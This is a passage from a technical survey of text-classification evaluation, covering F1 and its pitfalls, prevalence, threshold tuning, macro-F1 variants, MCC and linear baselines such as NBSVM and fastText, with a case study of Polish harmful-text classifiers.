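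David Lewis proposed the break-even point in 1992 and criticised it five years later. He pointed out that sometimes no threshold makes precision and recall equal, so the reported number is artificial. He added that users may not want them to be equal, and that a system with a high break-even point might not do well on other measures. *Mistake-Driven Learning in Text Categorization*, a Reuters study from 1997, describes its own break-even scores as "a hypothetical point, obtained by interpolation". *Wikipedia-based Semantic Interpretation for Natural Language Processing* still used the measure as established practice in 2014.

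F1 at a threshold chosen in advance measures the quality of the decisions a user would get. At the break-even point, F1 equals both precision and recall, so a classifier's best F1 over all thresholds is at least as high as its break-even point, but its F1 at a threshold chosen without the test labels can be lower. The two measures are therefore not interchangeable, although the survey's large table of Reuters results contains both. Rennie and colleagues give the change of measure as one likely reason their Naive Bayes macro average on Reuters was 27.0 when Yang and Liu had reported 38.9. When Lewis, Yang and colleagues (2004) published a larger successor to the Reuters collection, they listed thresholding among the paper's keywords, along with the classifiers.

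### What a single F1 leaves out

Substituting the counts into the harmonic mean gives

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Suppose two classifiers look for 90 relevant documents in a collection of 1,000.

| | Found | False alarms | Missed | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 45 | 5 | 45 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.643 | 0.950 |
| Classifier B | 81 | 81 | 9 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.643 | 0.910 |

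A is the better spam filter, because it rarely discards real mail. B is better for finding research papers for a medical review, where a person will check everything it flags. F1 does not separate them. A researcher who knows which kind of error matters more can use the general form

Fβ = (β² + 1)PR / (β²P + R)

where β is the importance of recall relative to precision. With β = 2, A scores 0.55 and B scores 0.78. With β = 0.5 the scores swap.

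The formula for F1 does not include true negatives. If the collection had 9,000 more irrelevant documents and A correctly ignored all of them, its accuracy would rise from 0.950 to 0.995 and its F1 would stay the same. Ignoring true negatives is useful when irrelevant documents are plentiful and easy to identify, but it also makes F1 depend on which class the researcher calls positive. A's F1 for the irrelevant class is 0.973. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, object to using F1 when sorting tumours into benign and malignant, because both kinds of error are serious.

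A classifier that labels every document positive has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the prevalence p, the share of documents that belong to the class. Its F1 is therefore 2p/(1 + p), which is 0.67 at a prevalence of 50% and 0.18 at 10%. Lipton and colleagues prove that if a classifier has learned nothing about a class, labelling every document positive maximises its expected F1.

This formula can show that a result is weak. Górski and colleagues compared Baszta, their classifier for harmful Polish text, with a rival called Sójka on HateCheck-PL, a set of short test cases that includes near-misses such as posts quoting hate speech to condemn it. Sójka had the higher F1, 0.767 to 0.644, but it flagged 66% of the harmless cases, while Baszta flagged 33%. The published rates imply that about 70% of the cases are hateful. A program that flagged every case would have an F1 of about 0.83,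 higher than either classifier's.

### How prevalence changes precision

Recall is measured only on true members of a class, and the false-positive rate only on non-members, so neither depends directly on how common the class is. Precision does. If r is recall, f is the false-positive rate and p is prevalence, then

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

The table shows a classifier with a recall of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 5%, applied to 10,000 documents.

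| Prevalence | Found | False alarms | Precision | F1 | F1 of flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.18 |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.02 |

Researchers often build balanced test sets because a random sample would contain few examples of a rare class. This classifier looks excellent on such a set, but in a stream of documents where 1% are positive, more than five of every six documents it flagged would be false positives.

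Prevalence can also change which of two classifiers has the higher F1. Classifiers A and B above have the same F1 at a prevalence of 9%. If their recall and false-positive rates stayed the same, B would lead by 0.90 to 0.66 on a balanced set, and A would lead by 0.49 to 0.17 at a prevalence of 1%. Some recent studies avoid this problem by reporting recall at a fixed false-positive rate, such as 1%.

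In one edition of the Reuters collection, 58% of the test documents have no topic, so they are negatives for every class. According to the survey, such documents tend to lower scores. Yang's k-nearest-neighbour classifier scored 0.69 on that edition and 0.82 to 0.85 on two others, although the training sets also differed.

Polish safety classifiers provide a modern example of how precision depends on prevalence. On PolyGuard-PL, a test set in which 44% of the prompts are harmful, Górski and colleagues measured an F1 of 0.816 and a false-positive rate of 7.0% for HerBERT-PL-Guard, which imply a precision of about 0.89. At a prevalence of 3%, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of about 0.25. Sójka's F1 on PolyGuard-PL was only 0.475. Sójka's developers had earlier tested both systems on real user traffic, where only a few percent of the messages were harmful, and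 reported a precision of 0.777 for Sójka and 0.316 for HerBERT-PL-Guard. The two tests also differ in their texts and definitions of harm, so prevalence may not explain the whole reversal in ranking, but it is enough to explain most of HerBERT-PL-Guard's fall in precision.

### Choosing the threshold

Many programs assign a label when its estimated probability exceeds 0.5. This threshold minimises errors if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning, for example, that 30% of the documents given a probability of 0.3 belong to the class. But it rarely maximises F1. Lipton and colleagues prove that, with calibrated probabilities, the best threshold for F1 is half the highest achievable F1.

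F1 equals twice the number of true positives divided by the sum of the number of flagged documents and the number of true members. Flagging one more document with probability s of being a true member adds 2s to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so F1 rises only if 2s is larger than the current F1. The best threshold is therefore half the best F1. A classifier whose best F1 is 0.60 should use a threshold of 0.30, and only a perfect classifier should use 0.5.

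Under this rule, whether a document gets a label depends on the other documents in the batch, because they affect the achievable F1. For classes that the model cannot recognise, the best threshold falls almost to zero. Lipton and colleagues found this when they used TF-IDF features and a linear model to assign medical index terms to articles. They set a threshold for each of the 26,853 possible terms to maximise macro-F1. The threshold for "Humans" was 0.458, half of its F1 of 0.916. The threshold for "Platypus" was 0.00023, and the system assigned very rare terms like this one to more than a third of all test articles.

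Researchers usually have to find the threshold by trial, because SVM scores are not probabilities and Naive Bayes probabilities are poorly calibrated. *Theory of Optimizing Pseudolinear Performance Measures* (2015) reports that threshold tuning raised the best F1 on an artificial data set with a rare class from 58.0% to 67.5%, the highest score possible on those data. Logistic regression reached only 56.5%, because it ranked the examples poorly and no threshold can correct that. Threshold tuning also affects how well linear SVMs do on legal texts.

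The threshold should be chosen on validation data, because one chosen on the test set fits that set's random variation. Lipton and colleagues call this a winner's curse, and it is especially likely with rare classes. Suppose that 1% of documents belong to a class and the classifier's scores are pure noise. Flagging every document then gives the best expected F1, about 0.02. But if the highest-scoring document happens to be positive, flagging only that one gives a higher measured F1 in any sample smaller than about 10,000 documents.

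A comparison is unfair if one system has a tuned threshold and the other runs at its default. A fair comparison is also hard when one system returns only a label, as prompted language models often do, because that system has one operating point while a linear classifier has a range of them. Górski and colleagues ran into this problem with Qwen3Guard-Gen, a small generative model that answers "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial". On a set of Polish social media posts, counting "controversial" as a flag instead of as safe raised the model's F1 from 0.263 to 0.623 and its false-positive rate from 7.8% to 46.8%. One way to compare a linear classifier with a label-only model is to set the classifier's threshold on validation data so that both have about the same recall, and then compare their precision on the test set.

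### Two formulas called macro-F1

The macro-F1 used so far is the average of the classes' F1 scores. Other papers average precision and recall separately over the classes, then take the harmonic mean of the two averages. In *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, Opitz and Burst (2019) named the first method "averaged F1" and the second "F1 of averages". *Sample Efficient Model Evaluation* (2021) defines macro-F1 the second way.

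For the 367 emails in the first section, the two formulas give 0.614 and 0.616. The second is never lower than the first, but Opitz and Burst prove that it can be higher by up to 0.5. One of their examples has 100 documents of class a and 10,100 of class b. The classifier labels all of class a correctly but only 100 documents of class b.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class a | 0.0099 | 1 | 0.0196 |
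| Class b | 1 | 0.0099 | 0.0196 |
| Average | 0.505 | 0.505 | 0.0196 |

The classifier misclassifies 98% of the documents. Its averaged F1 is 0.02, but its F1 of averages is 0.505 because high recall on one class makes up for low recall on the other.

Gaps this large are unusual. In simulations with more ordinary errors, Opitz and Burst found differences of up to two points on unbalanced data, which is still more than the 1.5-point gap between Naive Bayes and DistilBERT on AG News. The formulas can also rank two classifiers differently. In another example, biasing a classifier towards one class raised the F1 of averages from 0.50 to 0.55 but lowered averaged F1 from 0.49 to 0.48.

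Opitz and Burst recommend averaged F1, and ask researchers at least to report which formula they used. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) notes that the other formula, F1 of averages, has the advantage of a fixed chance level, equal to 1 divided by the number of classes. With two classes, random guessing gets an F1 of averages of about 0.50 whatever the split. Its averaged F1 changes with the split, and is about 0.37 when the classes are split 95% to 5%.

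Averaged F1 doesn't quite treat classes equally either, because improvements on rare labels raise it more. Lipton and colleagues consider two labels with prevalences of 50% and 10%. Assigning both labels to every example gives F1 scores of 0.67 and 0.18, for a macro-F1 of 0.42. Perfect predictions on the rare label would raise the macro-F1 to 0.83, compared with 0.59 for perfect predictions on the common label.

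### Averaging over folds

Cross-validation raises a similar question, because a researcher has to combine results from several folds. In *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies* (2010), Forman and Scholz worked through an example with a linear SVM and a class that made up 1% of 1,504 documents.

| Fold | True members | Found | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 100% |
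| 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 89% |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 13 | 38% |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 50% |

The same predictions give three different F1 figures. Averaging the four F1 scores gives 69%, averaging precision and recall before computing F1 gives 73%, and adding up the counts and computing F1 once gives 58%.

Forman and Scholz compared ways of calculating F1 in ten-fold cross-validation by simulating it a million times with classifiers whose true F1 they knew. Calculating F1 from the counts pooled across folds was almost unbiased. Averaging the folds' F1 scores gave results that were too low, particularly for rare classes, because a fold scores zero if the classifier flags nothing in it. This penalises cautious classifiers and favours ones that raise more false alarms. Some software skips such folds, which raises the average and favours cautious classifiers. In one example, the pooled F1 was 77%, but skipping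 one empty fold raised the average from 67% to 89%.

A researcher may not notice how the software computes F1. When Forman and Scholz checked Weka, a popular machine learning package, one of its interfaces pooled the counts by default and another averaged the F1 scores. They add that other mistakes are more common, including weak baselines, baselines with poor settings and leaks from the test set.

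### Alternatives to F1

Christen, Hand and Kirielle (2023) reviewed the history of the F-measure and found little theoretical justification for using the harmonic mean. They also argued that a measure that stresses one class seems inappropriate for general classification problems.

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) addresses the second complaint by using all four counts, including true negatives (TN):

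MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) ranges from −1 to 1 and does not change if the positive and negative classes are swapped. By convention, a program that flags everything scores 0. On HateCheck-PL, the published rates imply an MCC of about 0.19 for Baszta and 0.14 for Sójka, while F1 ranks Sójka higher. The MCC ranking seems more sensible, given how many harmless cases Sójka flagged.

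But MCC has some of the same limitations as F1. Classifiers A and B score 0.65 and 0.63, so MCC barely separates a classifier that predicts few positives from one that predicts many. It also depends on prevalence. For the classifier with 0.90 recall and a 5% false-positive rate, MCC falls from 0.85 at a prevalence of 50% to 0.36 at 1%.

A precision-recall curve shows performance across the whole range of thresholds. Researchers can summarise it by averaging precision at fixed levels of recall, and the survey describes a version that uses eleven levels from 0 to 1. The curve is useful when the eventual user will choose the threshold, but it can't be drawn for a system that returns only labels, because those labels give a single point. It also doesn't show whether the developers chose a good threshold. On an outside test set, an early version of Baszta ranked a randomly chosen self-harm prompt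 above a randomly chosen negative 94% of the time. But it gave the self-harm prompts an average probability of only 0.27, so a threshold of 0.5 would have missed many of them. Across all five categories, its macro-F1 at that threshold was 0.178.

If the costs of errors are known, the researcher can minimise the expected cost directly. When a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm and correct decisions cost nothing, the best threshold for calibrated probabilities is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.10. This threshold does not depend on the other documents in the batch. The survey notes that costs vary by application, so results are comparable only between papers that assume the same costs.

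*Selecting a classification performance measure* (2024) argues that the measure has to match the problem. In practice, habit seems to have influenced the choice more. The paper cites a meta-analysis in which 97% of the reported results were error rates. F1 is a reasonable common measure for comparing text classifiers if precision and recall appear beside it.

### The Polish safety classifier

Górski and colleagues fine-tuned HerBERT, a Polish encoder, to detect five categories of harmful text: hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. Their baselines used TF-IDF weights for single words, word pairs and sequences of three to five characters. The outside test set, Gadzi Język, contains 520 prompts that ask an AI system for something harmful.

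| | Validation macro-F1 | Validation micro-F1 | Outside macro-F1 | Outside micro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF, logistic regression | 0.868 | 0.883 | 0.462 | 0.642 |
| TF-IDF, Complement Naive Bayes | 0.717 | 0.763 | 0.393 | 0.690 |
| HerBERT, fine-tuned | 0.911 | 0.959 | 0.496 | 0.778 |

Logistic regression's macro-F1 is within 4.3 points of the encoder's on validation data and within 3.4 points on the outside set. Górski and colleagues conclude that much of the task depends on vocabulary and that the encoder's advantage on unfamiliar text is modest.

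The results on the outside set are different when measured by micro-F1. The encoder leads logistic regression by 13.6 points, and Naive Bayes overtakes logistic regression. But this is the crime-heavy test set from the first section, where flagging every prompt as crime and nothing else gives a higher micro-F1 than any of these three systems achieves.

Macro-F1 avoids that problem but rests on very few examples. The outside set contains 43 prompts with hate, 31 with self-harm, 18 with sexual content and only 4 with vulgarity. If a system with no false alarms found three of the four vulgar prompts instead of two, its vulgarity F1 would rise from 0.67 to 0.86 and its macro-F1 would rise by 3.8 points, which is more than the encoder's lead over logistic regression.

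The thresholds matter even more. The table shows the same trained encoder on the outside set with four ways of turning its scores into labels. The first three results use 348 of the prompts, and the last uses all 520.

| Thresholds | Macro-F1 | Safe texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for every category | 0.493 | not reported |
| Fitted on the other 172 outside prompts | 0.603 | not reported |
| The same, with temperature scaling | 0.699 | 100% |
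| Fitted on mixed safe and harmful text, with temperature scaling | 0.496 | 5.5% |

Temperature scaling divides a model's raw score by a constant before converting it to a probability. It cannot change how the model ranks documents within a category, so a fine enough threshold search could have produced the same labels without it. The ten-point gain probably comes from the search. The thresholds in the paper are all multiples of 0.025, and the crime threshold after scaling corresponds to a probability of about 0.00000014 before scaling, which a search in steps of 0.025 would miss. Because there were almost no crime-free prompts to tune on, the search selected a threshold that flags everything as crime.

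The encoder leads logistic regression by 3.4 points with thresholds suitable for real use and by 23.7 points when its thresholds are fitted to the outside set. The larger figure would be an unfair comparison, because Górski and colleagues did not fit the baseline's thresholds to that set. This kind of unequal tuning produced the short-lived lead mentioned in the first section, 0.699 against Sójka's 0.619. With equal tuning, Sójka led by 0.782 to 0.712, but the difference was not statistically significant.

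The validation comparison probably favours the baseline, because its thresholds were tuned on the same data used to score it, while the encoder's macro-F1 of 0.911 comes from a fixed threshold of 0.5. With tuned thresholds, the encoder reached 0.952 on a held-out half of a similar validation set, so the gap between two properly tuned systems may be closer to eight points than four.

### An order for reading the scores

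The first number to check is each class's prevalence, p, because a program that flags everything would get an F1 of 2p/(1 + p). An F1 near or below that value is no evidence of skill.

Per-class precision and recall come next, and the 2026 study of Eclipse bug reports is an example of why they are worth publishing. Together with prevalence, they also give the false-positive rate:

f = rp(1 − precision) / (precision × (1 − p))

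For Classifier A, the false positive rate is 0.50 × 0.09 × 0.10 / (0.90 × 0.91) = 0.0055. The reader can put this rate and the prevalence expected in actual use into the earlier formula for precision. At 1% prevalence, A's precision falls from 0.90 to 0.48.

The third thing to check is how the researchers chose the threshold, including which data they used, whether those data resemble the texts the classifier will be used on, and whether they chose every system's threshold the same way. The last things to check are the type of average, its formula, and the number of examples in the smallest class. If a paper reports only macro-F1 and doesn't define it, a two-point difference from another paper's score could come entirely from a difference in formulas.

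## 2004 to 2016: how features and regularisation set the strength of logistic regression and SVMs

Naive Bayes sets each word's weight by counting. Logistic regression and the linear SVM fit the weights to the training labels, and a setting called C limits how large those weights can grow. The effect of C depends on how the researcher scaled the features, so changing one and leaving the other at its default can lower accuracy by several points.

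### What the two methods minimise

Fan, Chang and colleagues (2008), in *LIBLINEAR*, which describes a software library for linear classification, write both methods in the same form. Each training document has a label y of +1 or −1 and a score s, the weighted sum of its features. The program looks for the weights w that minimise

½ Σ w(j)² + C × Σ loss(i)

The first sum runs over the words and penalises large weights. The second runs over the training documents and penalises poor fit. The methods differ only in the loss:

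- Logistic regression: log(1 + e^(−ys))
- Linear SVM: max(0, 1 − ys), or the square of this

A document with a score of 2 on the correct side of the decision boundary has a loss of 0.13 under logistic regression and 0 under the SVM. On the wrong side, the same score gives a loss of 2.13 under logistic regression and 3 under the SVM, or 9 if the SVM uses squared hinge loss.

C sets how heavily training errors are penalised relative to large weights. A small C keeps the weights near zero, and increasing it lets them grow to fit the training data more closely. Because C multiplies a sum of errors over documents, keeping the same C with ten times as many documents makes the regularisation about ten times weaker.

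Logistic regression and SVMs usually get similar scores. LIBLINEAR's FAQ recommends SVMs for speed and logistic regression for users who want probabilities.

### Feature scale as a prior

If a researcher multiplies a feature by 10, a weight one-tenth the size produces the same score, and the penalty on that weight is 100 times smaller. Scaling a feature up therefore weakens the regularisation on it.

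TF-IDF rescales every word in this way. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 film reviews contain "plot" and 10 contain "tedious". Their document-frequency factors are log(1000/500) = 0.693 and log(1000/10) = 4.605. The table shows the weight each word needs to lower a review's score by 1 per occurrence, and the penalty for that weight.

| | Weight, raw counts | Penalty | Weight, TF-IDF | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
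| plot | −1 | 0.50 | −1.443 | 1.041 |
| tedious | −1 | 0.50 | −0.217 | 0.024 |

With raw counts, the two words cost the same. With TF-IDF, "plot" costs 44 times as much as "tedious" for the same effect.

The difference affects how the classifier divides credit between words. For a negative review that contains each word once, considered alone, the regularisation penalty is smallest when the words share the reduction in score in proportion to their squared feature values. Each word gets half with raw counts, while "tedious" gets 98% with TF-IDF.

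In Bayesian terms, the penalty is a prior belief that each word's effect is probably close to zero. The prior for a word's effect per occurrence has a standard deviation of √C times the word's document-frequency factor. At C = 1, that is 0.69 for "plot" and 4.6 for "tedious". Using TF-IDF therefore means assuming, before training, that rare words matter more. This is reasonable for sorting news by topic, but less so when common words such as "not" carry much of the meaning.

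### When C = 1 is too strict

Length normalisation shrinks all the features at once. If every document has 50 different words, each recorded as 1, normalisation divides every value by √50, which has the same effect as dividing C by 50. C = 1 on the normalised rows regularises as strongly as C = 0.02 on the original ones.

The weights that minimise the logistic regression objective satisfy

w(j) = C × Σ y(i) × (1 − p(i)) × x(i, j)

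where x(i, j) is the value of word j in document i and p(i) is the probability the classifier gives to that document's correct label. Suppose a word occurs in five training documents, all positive, with a value of 0.2 in each. Since 1 − p(i) is below 1, the word's weight must be less than 5 × 0.2 × C. In a new document where its value is again 0.2, it adds less than 0.2 × C to the log-odds. At C = 1, this apparently perfect clue can raise a probability of 50% to no more than 55%. If its value were 1 instead of 0.2, the limit would be 99%.

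At the same C, an SVM with squared hinge loss is less strongly regularised than logistic regression. Its loss falls four times as steeply at a score of zero, so it has a larger effect on the weights relative to the penalty. Scikit-learn's default of C = 1 for both classifiers therefore doesn't regularise them equally.

C = 1 can also be the best value. Fan and colleagues tested the squared-loss SVM on 20 Newsgroups with unit-length features and values of C from 2^−15 to 2^10. Cross-validated accuracy peaked at 84.7% at C = 1 and was much lower at the smallest value (69.1%) than at the largest (83.8%).

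If the best C is the largest value in the search, accuracy may still have been rising when the search stopped, and the published score would then understate the method's accuracy. One benchmark from 2025, discussed later, stopped its logistic regression search at C = 1. Extending the range until accuracy falls or levels off avoids this problem but takes longer. With one of LIBLINEAR's algorithms, training took 2.1 seconds at C = 1 and 8.3 seconds at C = 100. LIBLINEAR can also run the search automatically.

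### Tuning features and C together

Yogatama and Smith (2015), in *Bayesian Optimization of Text Representations*, used a program to choose the features for logistic regression and the type and strength of its penalty. The features could be sequences of one to three words, weighted by count, TF-IDF or simple presence, with or without stop words (very common words such as "the"). For each task, the program tried 30 combinations on a development set, using the results so far to pick the next one, then ran the best one on the test set.

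| | Earlier linear result | Tuned logistic regression | Best neural or other complex model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford movie sentences | 79.4% (SVM) | 82.4% | 87.8% |
| Amazon electronics reviews | 90.7% (SVM) | 91.6% | 92.2% |
| IMDB film reviews | 90.6% (logistic regression) | 90.9% | 91.3% |
| 20 Newsgroups, all topics | 82.8% (logistic regression) | 87.8% | 84.0% |

On 20 Newsgroups, tuning raised logistic regression's score by five points, from below the best complex model to well above it. The tuned version used single words and pairs as features instead of sequences of up to five words. Tuning also helped on the short movie sentences, but logistic regression still trailed the best complex model there by more than five points.

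The program chose presence features in seven of the eight tasks and TF-IDF in the other. It kept the stop words in six. In seven tasks it chose the squared penalty over a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which sets many weights to exactly zero.

The penalty settings are harder to reuse because Yogatama and Smith do not say whether the reported "strength", which lies between 10 and 147 in every task, means C or its inverse. The results are good evidence for tuning the features and the penalty together, but not for any particular value of C.

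### Why presence is often enough

McCallum and Nigam found that multinomial Naive Bayes, which uses word counts, beat Bernoulli Naive Bayes, which does not. This seems to conflict with the preference for presence features, but the two classifiers differ in more than their input.

A later comparison on 28 classification problems isolated the effect of word frequency within a document. Its data included medical abstracts, reports of faulty medical devices, newswire, web pages and newsgroup messages. The researchers ran multinomial Naive Bayes on word counts and then on word presence alone, with the same formula and a smoothing constant of 0.01. They also ran a linear SVM on length-normalised TF-IDF, with and without the term-frequency factor.

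| Result on 27 problems with short or medium-length documents | Frequency better | Presence better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multinomial Naive Bayes | 6 | 20 | 1 |
| Linear SVM with document-frequency weights | 12 | 6 | 9 |

Naive Bayes did significantly better without word frequency. The SVM did slightly better with it, but the difference was not statistically significant. The earlier lead of multinomial naive Bayes over the Bernoulli version therefore probably came from something other than frequency, such as the terms that the Bernoulli version adds for absent words.

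Repeated words carry information, but most of it is already available from the first occurrence, because a word that has appeared once in a document is more likely to appear again. On the Reuters topic "earn", a classifier that used only second and later occurrences of words had a break-even point of 0.653, against 0.330 for random scores. Adding this information to a classifier based on word presence raised its break-even point only from 0.937 to 0.939.

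On the remaining problem set, which used about 160,000 full-length scientific papers, frequency improved the SVM's macro-averaged break-even point by 3.6 points when the features were single words. Adding word pairs helped more than adding frequency. Researchers should therefore try both kinds of weighting on long documents, but for most other documents the choice is unlikely to decide the outcome of a comparison.

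### NBSVM: Naive Bayes weights inside an SVM

TF-IDF ignores the labels, but Wang and Manning (2012), in *Baselines and Bigrams*, used them to set each feature's scale. Their method, NBSVM, has four steps for a task with two classes:

1. Record which words and word pairs each document contains, ignoring repeats.
2. For each feature, count the positive and the negative training documents that contain it, and add a smoothing constant of 1 to both counts. Divide each count by the total for its class. The log of the ratio between the two results is the log-count ratio, r.
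3. Replace each 1 in the document rows with that feature's r, and train a linear SVM on the new rows.
4. Average the SVM's weights with those of Naive Bayes.

With single words as features, the smoothed count of "cast" in the three short reviews from the first section is 2 out of a total of 8 in the positive class and 1 out of 10 in the negative class, so its log ratio is log(0.25/0.10) = 0.92. For "good", it is log(0.25/0.20) = 0.22. By the same arithmetic as before, the penalty for an equal effect on the score is 17 times as large for "good" as for "cast". The scaling is again a prior, this time favouring words whose use differs between the classes.

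The averaging in the last step uses the formula

w′ = (1 − β) × w̄ + β × w

where w̄ is the average size of the SVM's weights and β is 0.25. If every feature had the same weight, w̄, the classifier would rank documents as Naive Bayes does, because the features already contain r. The SVM can reverse the direction that Naive Bayes gives a word only if its own weight is negative and more than three times the average size. Wang and Manning describe this as trusting Naive Bayes unless the SVM is very confident.

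The table shows accuracy with single words and word pairs. The last three collections are pairs of newsgroups.

| Collection | Words per document | Naive Bayes | SVM | NBSVM | Best earlier result listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short movie reviews | 21 | 79.0 | 77.7 | 79.4 | 77.7 |
| Opinion phrases (MPQA) | 3 | 86.3 | 86.7 | 86.3 | 86.4 |
| Customer reviews | 20 | 80.0 | 80.8 | 81.8 | 81.4 |
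| Subjective or objective sentences | 24 | 93.6 | 91.7 | 93.2 | 90.0 |
| Long movie reviews | 787 | 85.9 | 87.4 | 89.5 | 90.2 |
| IMDB | 231 | 86.6 | 89.2 | 91.2 | 89.2 |
| Atheism or religion | 345 | 85.1 | 83.7 | 87.7 | 83 |
| Windows or graphics | 261 | 91.2 | 86.2 | 90.7 | 90 |
| Baseball or cryptography | 269 | 99.4 | 97.7 | 99.5 | 99 |

NBSVM was first or close to first on every task. Several of the methods it beat used sentence structure, sentiment dictionaries or additional unlabelled text. Adding word pairs raised the accuracy of all three classifiers by 0.2 to 3 points on every sentiment collection, but slightly lowered NBSVM's accuracy on all three newsgroup tasks.

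Wang and Manning conclude that Naive Bayes beats the SVM on short texts and loses to it on long reviews. They name the opinion phrases as the only exception among the short texts, but in their table the SVM also leads on customer reviews when both use word pairs, although that lead is within the margin of error. A bigger problem for their conclusion is that Naive Bayes won all three newsgroup tasks, where messages are longer than the average IMDB review, so document length cannot fully explain the results.

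The SVM's settings may partly explain why it trailed Naive Bayes. Wang and Manning fixed C at 0.1 for the SVM in every task and did not normalise for length, so the effective strength of regularisation varied with document length. Yogatama and Smith tuned logistic regression on two of the newsgroup tasks, and it scored 86.3% on atheism or religion and 92.1% on Windows or graphics. Both scores are higher than Naive Bayes's, although the setups differed slightly. On the Windows task, the SVM with fixed C had scored five points below Naive Bayes.

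The paper did not immediately change practice. According to the Stanford NLP Group's page for *Baselines and Bigrams*, at least two more papers from 2012 reported results on these collections no better than those of a linear classifier with word pairs. Even Yogatama and Smith, who reported 90.9% on IMDB, left NBSVM's higher 91.2% out of their comparison because they excluded ensembles.

### fastText and the deep networks of 2016

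By 2016, researchers were training deep neural networks to classify text from its individual characters. *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification* (Joulin, Grave and colleagues, 2016) tested whether the depth was necessary. Its program, fastText, learns a short list of numbers (ten in most of the experiments) for every word and word pair, averages the lists over a document, and passes the average to a linear classifier.

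| Accuracy (%) | AG News | Yelp, positive or negative | Yelp, 1 to 5 stars | Amazon, 1 to 5 stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts of words and word sequences | 92.0 | 95.6 | 56.3 | 54.3 |
| TF-IDF of words and word sequences | 92.4 | 95.4 | 54.8 | 52.4 |
| fastText with word pairs | 92.5 | 95.7 | 63.9 | 60.2 |
| Character-level network (char-CNN) | 87.2 | 94.7 | 62.0 | 59.5 |
| Very deep network (VDCNN) | 91.3 | 95.7 | 64.7 | 63.0 |

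FastText matched or beat the very deep network on the first two collections and trailed it by 0.8 and 2.8 points on the star ratings. One pass through the training data took fastText 1 to 10 seconds on a processor with 20 threads, while the deepest version of the network took 51 minutes to 7 hours on a graphics card.

On Yelp star ratings, fastText scores nine points higher than the TF-IDF baseline. With ten numbers per word and five classes, it can represent exactly the same decisions as an ordinary linear classifier on the same averaged features. Its lead must therefore come from the choice of features, their scaling or the training procedure, not from a more powerful type of model. Joulin and colleagues chose fastText's learning rate on a validation set but copied the baseline scores from an earlier paper.

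Adding word pairs raised fastText's accuracy on Yelp star ratings from 60.4% to 63.9%, but in the copied results, adding word sequences to a bag of words lowered accuracy from 58.0% to 56.3%. This is another reason to suspect those baselines, because extra features can lower a linear classifier's accuracy if the regularisation penalty is too weak. The deep network scored ten points higher than the TF-IDF baseline. A reader who compared only those two would have credited the whole gap to depth, although a shallow linear model could recover nine of the ten points.

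The averaging step also helps when there are many classes, because what the program learns about words from one class can be used for the others. On a task with 312,116 possible photo tags, fastText's top prediction was correct 46.1% of the time, compared with 35.6% for a similar earlier system.

### Stop words, vocabulary limits and other choices

Many English stop-word lists include "not", so removing stop words turns "not good film" into "good film" and prevents the classifier from using the pair "not good". Some recent baselines still remove stop words. *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?* (Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) did so and gave its linear classifier TF-IDF weights for single words. On Amazon reviews labelled positive, neutral or negative, this classifier averaged 57.4%, compared with 73.0% for the encoder RoBERTa and 75.1% for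 GPT-4o-mini with a few examples.

The experiment does not show how much of that gap came from the features, and comparing classifiers was not its main purpose. Given the results above, though, single words with stop words removed are a poor choice of features for sentiment. On offensive tweets, where individual words are more informative, the same method scored 79.0%, slightly ahead of GPT-4o-mini at 78.2%.

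A vocabulary limit can also discard useful features. Scikit-learn's *max_features* option keeps the most frequent terms, so a low limit removes many of the rare words that TF-IDF would have weighted most heavily. By contrast, an informal reimplementation of NBSVM in notebook.community's *Some Baselines for Sentiment Analysis* used nearly five million features for 25,000 IMDB reviews and scored 92.0%. The same program scored 88.1% with counts of single words. The larger version also recorded presence instead of counts and treated punctuation marks as words, so vocabulary size may not explain the whole difference.

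Character n-grams, usually sequences of three to five characters, let related forms such as "tedious" and "tediously" share features. They help most with misspelled text and with languages that have many word endings, such as Polish. They add many features, so the researcher needs to tune the regularisation parameter C again.

Sublinear counts, such as 1 + log(tf), are a compromise between presence and raw frequency. The choice between raw counts and TF-IDF often matters only modestly when the classifier is otherwise sound. *Predictive keywords*, a study of blogs and news, found a small advantage for TF-IDF with an SVM. The difference was highly statistically significant, but the test used 1,000 resamplings of the same data, which can make even a trivial difference significant.

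### Default settings on a 2025 disinformation task

The same choice can matter much more under default settings. In *Four Shades of Life Sciences*, Seidlmayer, Galke and Förstner (2025) collected 2,603 health texts in four classes: scientific, popular, alternative-medicine and disinformative. They ran five classifiers, once on counts and once on TF-IDF with a limit of 1,000 features. They left the four scikit-learn classifiers at their default settings.

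| F1 | Counts | TF-IDF |
|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 0.875 | 0.970 |
| Logistic regression | 0.835 | 0.929 |
| Random forest | 0.920 | 0.940 |
| XGBoost | 0.960 | 0.949 |
| AdaBoost | 0.759 | 0.659 |

The best encoder, BioBERT, scored 0.986 using up to 2,500 tokens of each text. Mistral 7B, a language model that Seidlmayer and colleagues fine-tuned on the same task, scored 0.964. The linear SVM beat Mistral when it used TF-IDF but trailed it by nearly nine points when it used word counts, so a comparison using only counts would have shown a clear win for the language model.

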